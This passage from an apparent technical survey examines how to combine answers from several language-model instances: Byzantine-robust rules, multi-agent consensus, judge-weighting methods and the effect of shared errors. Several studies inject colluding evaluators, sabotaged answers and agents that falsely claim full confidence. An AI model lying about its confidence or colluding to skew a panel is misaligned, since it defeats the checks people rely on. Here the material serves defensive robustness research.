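Krum uses only one of the n outputs. MultiKrum averages the m outputs with the lowest Krum scores, which reduces noise when the outputs are gradients or numerical scores. MultiKrum does not suit free-text answers because it averages outputs instead of selecting one.

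In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version was robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) limited the error of a variant in terms of the largest distance between two sound vectors. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, then proved a bound for MultiKrum itself in terms of the variance of the sound vectors. Their measure, κ*, is the smallest κ that satisfies the bound of Allouah and colleagues, in which the squared error is at most κ times this variance. It can be finite only if n > 2f. For MultiKrum,

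κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × min{(√2 + 1)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²}.

The proof has two main steps. First, the average of the m lowest scores is at most the average score of the sound vectors. If each score is an average of squared distances, this is at most twice the variance of the sound vectors. Second, at least n − 2f of the n − f points nearest to any vector must be sound, so a vector with a low score is near many sound vectors and cannot be far from their average.

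With n = 100 and f = 10, the bounds put κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90. Because these ranges overlap, they do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust, although Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which MultiKrum did better.

The definition leaves out the case where all n − f sound vectors are identical. The stated reason is that these vectors form a majority, so any reasonable rule should return their common value. But that value is wrong if the majority shares an error.

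### DecentLLMs: workers and evaluators

In some earlier systems for language models, one agent acts as leader and proposes an answer, which the others accept or reject. A faulty leader wastes a round, and a mediocre proposal may get enough votes to pass. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Worker agents answer the question separately. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual and logical consistency, and send each other their scores. Each evaluator then calculates the geometric median of each answer's score vectors and returns the answer with the highest result. The design assumes signed messages, a known limit on delays, and an honest majority in each group.

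On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two leader-based methods. Jo did not run the leader-based methods on these questions, but assumed that the leader would propose the answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list, which is fourth or fifth with nine workers. The comparison therefore shows that the top-ranked answer was right more often than lower-ranked ones, but not that it was right more often than an ordinary vote on the options. The evaluators also included models much stronger than the workers, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and might have done as well by answering the questions themselves.

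Jo tested resistance to faulty evaluators on a single question with ten answers and eight honest evaluators. One worker's answer had been sabotaged with advertisements and altered numbers. Jo then added colluding evaluators that gave this answer full marks and every honest worker's answer zero. A correct answer still won with six colluders, but the sabotaged one won with seven.

Seven out of 15 is less than half, so the geometric median had not reached its breakdown point, but even a finite error can change the ranking. The seven colluders give identical vectors. If the eight honest vectors pull in sufficiently different directions, their combined pull is weaker than that of the seven, and the geometric median is exactly the colluders' vector.

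The ordinary median of the total scores would have resisted all seven dishonest scores. For the best answer, seven zeros would lower the median to the lowest honest score, which was 66 out of 100. For the sabotaged answer, seven perfect scores would raise it only to the highest honest score, 39.

The honest evaluators also shared an error on the same question. Three of them scored a wrong answer at 95 or more, and its combined score was 83.0, ahead of 80.4 for a correct answer.

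### Weighting answers by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a method that uses agents' confidence to decide which answers to trust. It obtains an agent's confidence either by asking the agent for a number from 0 to 1 or by training a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Each agent adopts a connected agent's answer if that answer has higher confidence than its own. The system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

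Zheng and colleagues tested seven agents, six of which they call Byzantine, and report tolerating a Byzantine share far above the classical limit of one third. The six were weaker models making their own mistakes, for example six GPT-3.5-turbo agents alongside one GPT-4o-mini. Each test had ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

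With the classifier, only one agent in seven was right at the start, but the group was right on all ten questions in every network tested. Self-reported confidence was less reliable. When all the agents were connected, the group was right on nine of ten mathematics questions but only three of ten questions about whether a request is safe to answer.

These "Byzantine" agents were much less harmful than the term suggests. In that mathematics test, 70% of the initial answers were right, so the six weak agents must have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the strong agent was always right. None of them lied about its confidence, as a true Byzantine agent could. The result therefore avoids the classical limit, without overturning it, by assuming that confidence is honest and informative. Under that assumption, a confident minority can defeat a wrong majority, which neither a vote nor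 Krum is designed to allow.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT with agents that do lie. Each adversary sent stored answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1.0. Lee and colleagues also proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore the senders' confidence and score the answers themselves. In each round, an agent does the following:

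1. It sends its current answer to the agents it is connected to and scores the answers it receives.
2. It finds the answers that it scores below its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
3. It revises its answer after reading those that remain.

The main experiments had seven agents: four runs of a strong model, two of a weaker one, and one adversary. F was 3, and the agents exchanged answers for six rounds, which takes 91 model calls per question. The last test below had three adversaries and no weak agents. The table gives results for networks in which every agent is connected to every other.

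| Mathematics test | One strong agent, before exchange | Final majority, CP-WBFT | Final majority, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Self-Anchored Consensus resisted the adversaries far better than CP-WBFT did, but it did not always improve on a single strong agent. On HMMT-25, the four strong agents were right on every problem before any discussion, so an immediate vote among the seven would have been right every time. Six rounds of discussion led to errors on about 7% of the problems. Lee and colleagues do not report a vote before discussion for the other tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain on MATH-500 came from discussion.

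The method requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more connections outside its own group. This condition ensures that discarding F messages per agent cannot split the network into isolated parts. If at most F of an agent's connections are unreliable, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer.

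The guarantee is about scores that the agent's own model assigns. If that model scores a common mistake too highly, the agent can keep the mistake and discard the correct answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may stay stuck this way even if its neighbours are reliable.

### What exchanging answers does to independence

Lee and colleagues' results also show that exchanging answers removes differences between agents. In the fully connected CP-WBFT network, strong agents solved 81% of the MATH problems before the exchange and weak agents solved 23%. Afterwards, both groups solved about 49%. On AIME 2025, both groups fell to zero. CP-WBFT agents adopt the answer with the highest confidence, so a later vote mostly counts copies of that answer.

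With Self-Anchored Consensus, the two groups remained further apart on the MATH problems, at 34% and 78%. Exchange can also help, and on MATH-500 it raised weak agents from 42% to 55% while strong agents improved slightly. But an agent that has read the others' answers no longer provides an independent vote, even if its first answer was independent. A system that uses agreement as evidence should therefore record the answers before any exchange.

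### Combining probability vectors

In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) combine the probabilities that several models assign to each option. A central program reads all n models' probability vectors. On any question, up to f < n/2 of these vectors may be corrupted, and the faulty models can differ between questions.

The program could use a robust average, such as a trimmed mean, and choose the option with the highest value. Dhasade and colleagues give an example in which an estimate close to the correct average still selects the wrong option. Three sound models give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03). Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the first option wins. An estimate of (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is only 0.014 away, but it selects the second option.

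The decision is safe if the average favours its top option by a wide enough margin. For a trimmed mean, Dhasade and colleagues prove that corruption cannot change the decision if this margin is at least

2(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f)))σ,

where κ = (6f/(n − 2f))(1 + f/(n − 2f)). For each option, the uncorrupted probabilities have a standard deviation across the models, and σ is the largest of these. With 17 models and four faults, the required margin is about 5.6σ. If σ is 0.1, the top option must lead by 0.56, so the guarantee covers only questions on which the average is very decisive.

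The paper proposes DeepSet-TM, which learns how to combine the models' probability vectors. One small neural network transforms each vector, a trimmed mean combines the results, and a second network turns the combined result into a choice. During training, the program repeatedly picks up to f models and adjusts their probabilities to maximize the error. The order of the models does not affect the output, which greatly reduces the number of attacks to consider.

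Dhasade and colleagues tested it on image and news classifiers, not on models that generate text. In the main tests, four of the 17 models sent corrupted vectors. In several of the attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the aggregator and chose all four vectors together.

| Test | Best fixed rule, worst attack | DeepSet-TM, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 categories) | 27.8% | 48.2% |
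| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 categories) | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News (news topics) | 55.3% | 77.5% |

The theory bounds the error rate under attack by the error rate of the uncorrupted combination plus the probability that an attack changes its decision. Robust averaging reduces only the second term, while errors that the uncorrupted models share contribute to the first. DeepSet-TM might learn to correct some of these shared errors because it trains on labelled examples, but the experiments do not measure this separately.

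### How many instances fail at once

The experiments differ in what they count as a fault.

| Experiment | Faulty participants | Source of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Jo, one question | Up to seven evaluators, with eight honest ones | Injected and coordinated |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six of seven agents | Natural errors of weaker models, on selected questions |
| Lee and colleagues, main tests | One adversary and two weak agents out of seven | Injected false confidence, plus natural errors |
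| Lee and colleagues, HMMT-25 | Three of seven agents | Injected, all using the same strategy |
| Dhasade and colleagues, main tests | Four of 17 models | Injected, with coordinated attacks |

Coordinated attacks are a severe test because the faulty participants can choose the most damaging outputs. But the experiments limit how many participants an attacker controls. They also include no common cause meant to mislead the honest participants, who therefore share errors only when these occur naturally.

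For language models, a limit on the number of faults has to be a limit on how many instances are wrong on the same question. Their average error rate does not determine that number. A broken machine may stay broken, so an operator can estimate how many machines are faulty, but a language model can be right on one question and wrong on the next.

Suppose seven instances are each wrong on 10% of questions. On average, 0.7 of them are wrong per question, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, more than two instances are wrong on 2.6% of questions and more than three on 0.27%. In the common-cause model with ρ = 0.4, these figures are 5.5% and 4.2%. Raising the tolerance from two faults to three therefore reduces the share of questions with too many faults by about 90% if errors are independent, but by only about a quarter in the common-cause model, because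 all seven instances copy the same mistake on 4% of questions.

With nine outputs, Krum can tolerate at most three faults and a majority vote at most four. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, so the number of faults on those items exceeded both limits.

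## Weighting votes by how the models depend on each other

Plain voting, the geometric median and Krum handle one question at a time. If the same models have answered thousands of questions, a program can also use their past answers to give more weight to models that seem reliable and to count two near-copies as little more than one vote. Most methods that do this need no answer key, so they have to infer which models are right from which ones agree with each other.

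### Dawid–Skene and the problem of copies

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was patient records. For language models, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the majority's answers as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each model's votes with the provisional answers to estimate how often it makes each kind of error.
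3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, with more weight on models that seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The procedure assumes conditional independence, meaning that for a given correct answer, one model's error does not make another's more likely. Under that assumption, a model that agrees with the others unusually often must be right unusually often. Copies of a model can agree often without being right often, because they agree with each other even when they are wrong.

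Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions. A and B always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. C, D and E are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The estimates then develop like this:

| | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 70% | 80% |
| First estimate | 84.1% | 77.9% |
| Second estimate | 87.9% | 72.3% |
| Third estimate | 94.9% | 66.2% |
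| Final estimate | 100% | 62% |

A and B need only one more vote to form a majority, so they match the provisional answers more often than the better models do. The procedure therefore gives them more weight, which moves the provisional answers closer to theirs. After the second estimate, A and B together outweigh the other three combined, so the final answers are A's, which are right 70% of the time. A plain majority would have been right 84.8% of the time, and a majority of C, D and E alone 89.6%.

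Dawid–Skene has had mixed results on real panels. In Kohli's tests, it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, which Kohli attributes to correlation, but raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain closed about 11% of the gap to independent voting, the most that any stable weighting method achieved on Kohli's four datasets. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report much larger losses on two sets of comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, where Dawid–Skene was right about 55% of the time and a plain majority about 70%. Dawid–Skene beat the majority on three of their other four datasets.

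### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

If the models' accuracies are known, the best weights have a simple formula. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call the method Optimal Weight. For questions with m options, a model with accuracy p gets the weight

w = log((m − 1)p / (1 − p)),

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. A model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outvotes five of the second kind. With four options, it outvotes only two of them, because independent models rarely agree on the same wrong option.

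Ai and colleagues prove that no rule is more accurate than this weighted vote if the models are conditionally independent and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a plain majority vote.

A program without an answer key can estimate accuracies from agreement rates. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which gives 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With three models, we can solve for each accuracy:

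(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates are a₁₂ = 74%, a₁₃ = 66% and a₂₃ = 62%, the first model must be right 90% of the time, assuming it is better than chance. Ai and colleagues fit all the accuracies at once by least squares, but their method uses the same relationship. Copies also distort the estimates. If the first two models are copies with 70% accuracy and the third is independent with 80%, the formula gives 100% for each copy and 62% for the third, the same wrong values that Dawid–Skene gave above.

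Their second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not use the models' accuracies. It takes the number of votes for each answer, subtracts a predicted number, and returns the answer with the largest difference. The prediction is based on how often, for every pair of models i and j, i gave that answer on past questions when j gave an answer other than j's current one.

With two options, this reduces to a weighted vote. Let gⱼ be the average of 2a − 1 over the other models, where a is the rate at which model j agrees with each one. Model j's weight is 1 + gⱼ, so models that agree more with the rest count for more. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess. The majority, with ties broken at random, is right 7/8 of the time. Their method is always right because the two good models agree with each other and so get more weight.

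Models with correlated errors also get extra weight under this rule. In the five-model example, A and B each get a weight of 1.43, while C, D and E get 1.30 despite being more accurate. The difference is too small to change any verdict, so the method does as well as majority voting and much better than Dawid–Skene.

Ai and colleagues prove that the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under Inverse Surprising Popularity as under a majority vote. A larger average lead usually, but not always, means more correct verdicts. Ai and colleagues also extend the proof to questions of varying difficulty, which makes the models' errors correlated across questions. They still assume that every model does better than chance on every question, so the proof does not cover questions that mislead most models.

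They tested panels of four models, one from each of four families, without giving the methods any correct answers. The table shows the panel with the strongest model from each family. The ARMMAN task was to predict which women would drop out of a maternal-health phone programme in India.

| Dataset | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Majority | Best single model |
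|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 73.7% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority vote are about half a point to one and a half points. Gains reached 14.2 points among the other 15 panels, some of which mixed strong and weak models, where weighting by reliability can help more. Across all the panels and datasets, Optimal Weight with accuracies fitted by least squares beat majority vote in 98% of cases, and Inverse Surprising Popularity did so in 86%.

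### Ising models of agreement between judges

To discount copies, a program must represent the dependence between models directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets. Each judge's vote Jⱼ is 0 or 1, and if the correct label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

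exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote 1 and depends on y. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies would suggest, and negative if they do so less often.

If the couplings are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that account for the dependence. If the couplings differ between the labels, the best rule also takes pairs of votes into account, because agreement between two judges is then itself evidence about the label.

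The paper's three-judge example shows how dependence between the judges can reverse a verdict. The labels 0 and 1 are equally common, and the judges vote 0, 1 and 1.

| Correct label | Judge 1 votes 1 | Judge 2 votes 1 | Judge 3 votes 1 | Votes are exactly 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 2.8% | 98.0% | 0.48% |
| 1 | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.5% | 0.02% |

A rule that assumes independence multiplies the evidence from each judge. Judge 1's vote of 0 is 8.5 times as likely if the label is 1, and judge 2's vote of 1 is 13.8 times as likely. Judge 3's vote is 3.8 times as likely if the label is 0. Combining these ratios gives label 1 a probability of 96.8%. But judges 2 and 3 rarely both vote 1, especially when the label is 1. The three votes together are 25 times as likely if the label is 0, so the true probability of label 1 is only 3.8%.

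The example is unusual because judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than they are right, and because these votes occur on only 0.25% of items. Over all eight possible sets of votes, accounting for the dependence raises accuracy from 83.8% to 86.2%. On their conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues use a simpler case, in which judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If both vote 1, their agreement can be stronger evidence for 0 than their votes are for 1.

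Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that this effect can persist with any number of judges. Suppose that judges split their votes when the label is 0 and nearly all vote the same way, whether for 0 or for 1, when the label is 1. Even a near-unanimous vote for 0 is then evidence that the label is 1. A rule that accounts for this pattern makes almost no errors with a large panel, whereas a rule that assumes independence keeps making them. The proof applies to a rule that uses the true probabilities. They leave open whether estimating those probabilities from unlabelled votes would lead to the same rule.

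In the experiments, the program estimated everything from unlabelled votes. Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, each voted on between 1,000 and 3,000 items for the program to learn from.

| Task | Ising, couplings differ by label | Ising, same couplings | Weighted vote assuming independence | Plain majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 91.2% | 89.9% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
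| Is a comment toxic? | 79.2% | 78.0% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Is a summary correct? | 80.1% | 80.6% | 73.7% | 56.1% |

These gains are several times larger than those of Ai and colleagues. Part of the gain over the plain majority probably has little to do with dependence. On summaries, about half of which were correct, the majority did little better than chance, which suggests the judges leaned towards one verdict. A weighted vote can partly correct this by moving the threshold. The gain of 6 to 10 points over the weighted vote is better evidence that modelling dependence helps. The comparison does not include the best single judge.

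The estimated couplings also show which judges vote alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks. On toxicity, the average coupling was 0.44 between Anthropic's models and 0.30 between models from different companies. But on summaries, DeepSeek's two models were coupled slightly less than models from different companies. These couplings measure the dependence that remains once the label is fixed, so they are on a different scale from ρ.

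An algorithm may fail to detect which models depend on each other if the correlated group is large. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) simulated 20 classifiers labelling 10,000 items, with some of the classifiers forming one correlated group. When the group had up to six classifiers, an algorithm designed to find it did about as well as the best possible rule. Larger groups were harder to identify, and accuracy began to fall when the algorithm got the structure wrong.

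### CARE and the strongest shared factor

Judges may also agree because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as length. Zhao and colleagues call such a feature a confounder. Their method, CARE, assumes that hidden quality and one or more hidden confounders together produce the judges' scores. For numerical scores, it works in three steps:

1. It calculates the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how pairs of judges are related after accounting for all the others.
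2. It splits this matrix into a part with few nonzero entries, for direct links between particular judges, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain.
3. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality, and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

The third step is the weak point because if judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the strongest factor is length, and CARE returns a precise estimate of length instead of quality. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest either using a small set of items with human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second option would not help if every judge overrates length to a similar degree.

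The experiments used 11 to 20 small models as judges, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest average error on all six scoring datasets. The headline error reduction of 26.8% is for UltraFeedback and compares CARE with a majority vote on the scores. Compared with the plain average, which suits numerical scores better, CARE reduced error by 9% on UltraFeedback and by 5% to 33% across the six datasets.

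On the six classification and preference datasets, a second version of CARE was 3 to 21 percentage points more accurate than majority vote. This version needs three groups of judges that are independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed. The first version was less consistent. On the preference dataset SHP, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for majority vote.

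Many judges accept a response such as "Thought process:" as correct even though it doesn't answer the question, and one experiment tested this shared error. For six kinds of empty response, majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of the responses. CARE accepted none of the responses for two kinds, but 37% to 50% for the other four. The test contained no correct responses, so it doesn't show how many of those CARE would have rejected.

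### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 for human crowds. It is meant for questions that most voters get wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea of a surprisingly popular answer with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose that 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of the others to agree. The remaining 20% know the answer, but they also know that Philadelphia is the better-known city, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular,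 with 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%.

The rule requires an informed minority that answers correctly and predicts that most others will answer incorrectly. Without any informed voters, a gap between the actual and predicted votes doesn't reliably indicate the correct answer.

Ai and colleagues tested a version that predicts votes from past answers instead of asking the models. With two options, this version gives model j a weight of 1 − gⱼ, so models that often agree with the others count for less. Ai and colleagues prove that it gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does, again for models that are conditionally independent and at least as good as chance, in which case there is no misled majority to correct.

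### Five rules tested on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked whether any rule based on the models' own answers, confidence or predictions makes them more truthful. They used five open-weight models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions:

- 100 factual questions from BoolQ;
- 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense;
- 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended;
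- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, which control how random its output is. It also stated its confidence and predicted how other models would answer, 25 times each at both temperatures. The five rules were a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular answer. The team applied these rules to each model separately and to all five models together, which gave 125 votes per question.

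No rule was consistently better than a single sample. On the questions about later events, all the rules did about as well as guessing. The results on BoolQ at the higher temperature were more favourable:

| Model | Single sample | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
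| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 72.1% |

On average, these three rules gained about two points over a single sample. With 100 questions, the confidence interval for each rule extends 7 to 10 points on either side, so the experiment could not reliably detect gains as small as those Ai and colleagues reported.

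On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single samples were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that reversing the surprisingly popular rule, so that it chose the other answer, gave 80% accuracy. But reversing almost any rule works when models are usually wrong on such questions, and reversing single samples would have given roughly 72% to 90%. On the other datasets, the reversed rule did about as well as guessing, so someone without the answers would not know when to reverse it.

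The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. They were much better at predicting other models' answers, but this doesn't help find the right answer when the other models are wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to flag risky questions rather than to choose answers.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made a model's samples more varied but changed its most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

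A control experiment tested whether models agree even when a question has no correct answer. Each of 10,000 prompts contained 32 random characters and asked the model to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as their letter frequencies predict and 1 when they always agree. If both models chose each letter a quarter of the time, 0.35 would mean that they agreed on 51% of prompts instead of 25%. Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this, and kappa corrects for a common preference for one letter, so the models must have reacted similarly to particular strings. The experiment does not show how much this correlation between arbitrary choices contributes to errors on real questions.

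### Why the results differ

The studies compare different methods with different baselines.

| Study | Voters | Method | Baseline | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Dawid–Skene | Majority | −1.3 to +0.8 points |
| Ai and colleagues | 4 strong models | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Majority | +0.5 to +1.5 points |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | 10 models | Ising, couplings differ by label | Weighted vote | +6 to +10 points |
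| Zhao and colleagues | 11–20 small models | CARE, second version | Majority | +3 to +21 points |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | 5 models, 25 samples each | Five rules | Single sample | No consistent gain |

None of the five rules in the last row learns from the models' votes on other questions. The negative result therefore applies to voting, confidence and predicted popularity, and does not contradict the gains from Ising models or CARE, which learn from whole datasets.

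Majority voting is also easy to beat when judges are weak or lean towards one verdict. The gains shrink or disappear when methods are compared with the best single judge instead. The best model beat both of Ai and colleagues' methods on MMLU, and it beat every stable weighting method on three of Kohli's four datasets, although identifying the best model normally requires an answer key.

The type of question also affects how well combining answers works. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that it works in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers. But Wang and colleagues gained almost 18 points on word problems by voting alone. Wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question.

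Weighting votes by dependence does not always help either. Kohli used the correct answers to estimate the models' error correlations and calculated weights from them. These weights closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

### Which bloc is right

A program that models dependence can detect that three judges always vote together and count them as one, but it cannot determine from the votes alone whether that bloc is more reliable than another. Suppose that A, B and C always agree with each other, and so do D and E. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, one bloc is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The two blocs agree on 58% of questions (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If we swap the two accuracies, every pattern of votes remains exactly as common as before, so no amount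 of unlabelled data can show which bloc is more accurate.

With a third independent bloc, the program could calculate the accuracies from the agreement rates, using the formula above. But accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce the same agreement rates as accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the program has to assume that most blocs are better than chance. That assumption can fail when a majority shares an error, and votes alone then provably cannot identify the truth.

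People could identify the better of the two blocs by checking a few questions on which they disagree. The better bloc is right on 86% of these questions, so it has a 99% chance of being right on most of a sample of ten. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a limited number of correct answers is usually better used to calibrate the full panel, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, than to remove the least accurate judges. In the example, though, both blocs give the same wrong answer on 4% of questions, and no weighting of their votes can correct those errors.

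## When most or all instances share the error

When most instances share an error, the correct answer may still be among those collected, but the aggregation rule would have to select it over the majority's answer. If every instance is wrong, the system can't get the correct answer by choosing among theirs.

### Seven answers, four of them wrong in the same way

Suppose the correct answer is the point (0, 0), which could represent two scores or a two-dimensional embedding. Three of seven instances answer (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other four share an error and all answer (4, 0).

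| Rule | What it does with the seven answers | Output | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Counts four identical answers | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Largest cluster | Finds four answers together and at most three elsewhere | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle of 0, 0, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 and of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Geometric median | Returns the point where more than half of the answers coincide | (4, 0) | 4 |
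| Krum, f = 2 | Gives (4, 0) a score of 0 and the others 12, 18 and 20 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| MultiKrum, f = 2, m = 5 | Averages the four shared errors and (1, 0) | (3.4, 0) | 3.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two highest and two lowest values of each coordinate | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Mean | Averages everything | (2.43, 0.14) | 2.43 |

The first five rules return the shared error exactly. For the two medians, this follows from their resistance to a corrupted minority. A rule that tolerates any three corrupted answers out of seven must also work when (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the corrupted ones. The four sound answers would then all be (4, 0), so their variance would be zero. The guarantee that Allouah and colleagues use limits the squared error to a multiple of that variance, so the rule must return (4, 0). The rule receives the same seven answers when the four matching answers are wrong, so it also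 returns (4, 0) in that case. *RoPoLL* notes that votes on yes-or-no questions have the same threshold of one half.

Krum with f = 2 is guaranteed to tolerate only two corrupted answers, and four identical ones are enough to make it return the wrong answer. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, also set to tolerate two, return results between the correct answer and the shared error. If five instances had answered (4, 0), both of these methods would have returned exactly (4, 0).

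The mean comes closest because it weights all answers equally, including the three without the shared error. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) says averaged forecasts succeed because averaging cancels partly independent errors and preserves the shared signal. Averaging also preserves a shared error, in proportion to the share of instances that make it. If 60% of a large group are off by 4 and the rest scatter evenly around the truth, the mean is off by 2.4 and the medians by 4. If only 40% share the error, the mean is off by 1.6, and the median is usually closer. But being closer may not matter in practice. If the system rejects anything that scores above 2, 2.43 and 4 lead to the same wrong decision.

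With text, the mean's advantage mostly disappears, because no recommendation lies partway between giving a drug and withholding it. A program would have to return the existing answer nearest to the mean, which here is (1, 0), only slightly nearer than (4, 0). That answer is closer to the truth but still incorrect. It is an improvement only if answers with embeddings near the correct one are less wrong, and Frias and Cao found in their tests that opposite statements often have very similar embeddings.

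### What more samples do

Suppose each instance has a 60% chance of answering a particular yes-or-no question wrongly, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong 68% of the time with five instances, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, since adding instances brings the share of wrong votes closer to 60% and so makes a wrong majority more likely.

A larger sample also makes the wrong answer look better supported. Each instance is right only 40% of the time on this question, so 101 instances would typically vote 61 to 40 for the wrong answer. A program that wrongly assumes each instance is right 60% of the time would calculate odds of 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1, in favour of that answer.

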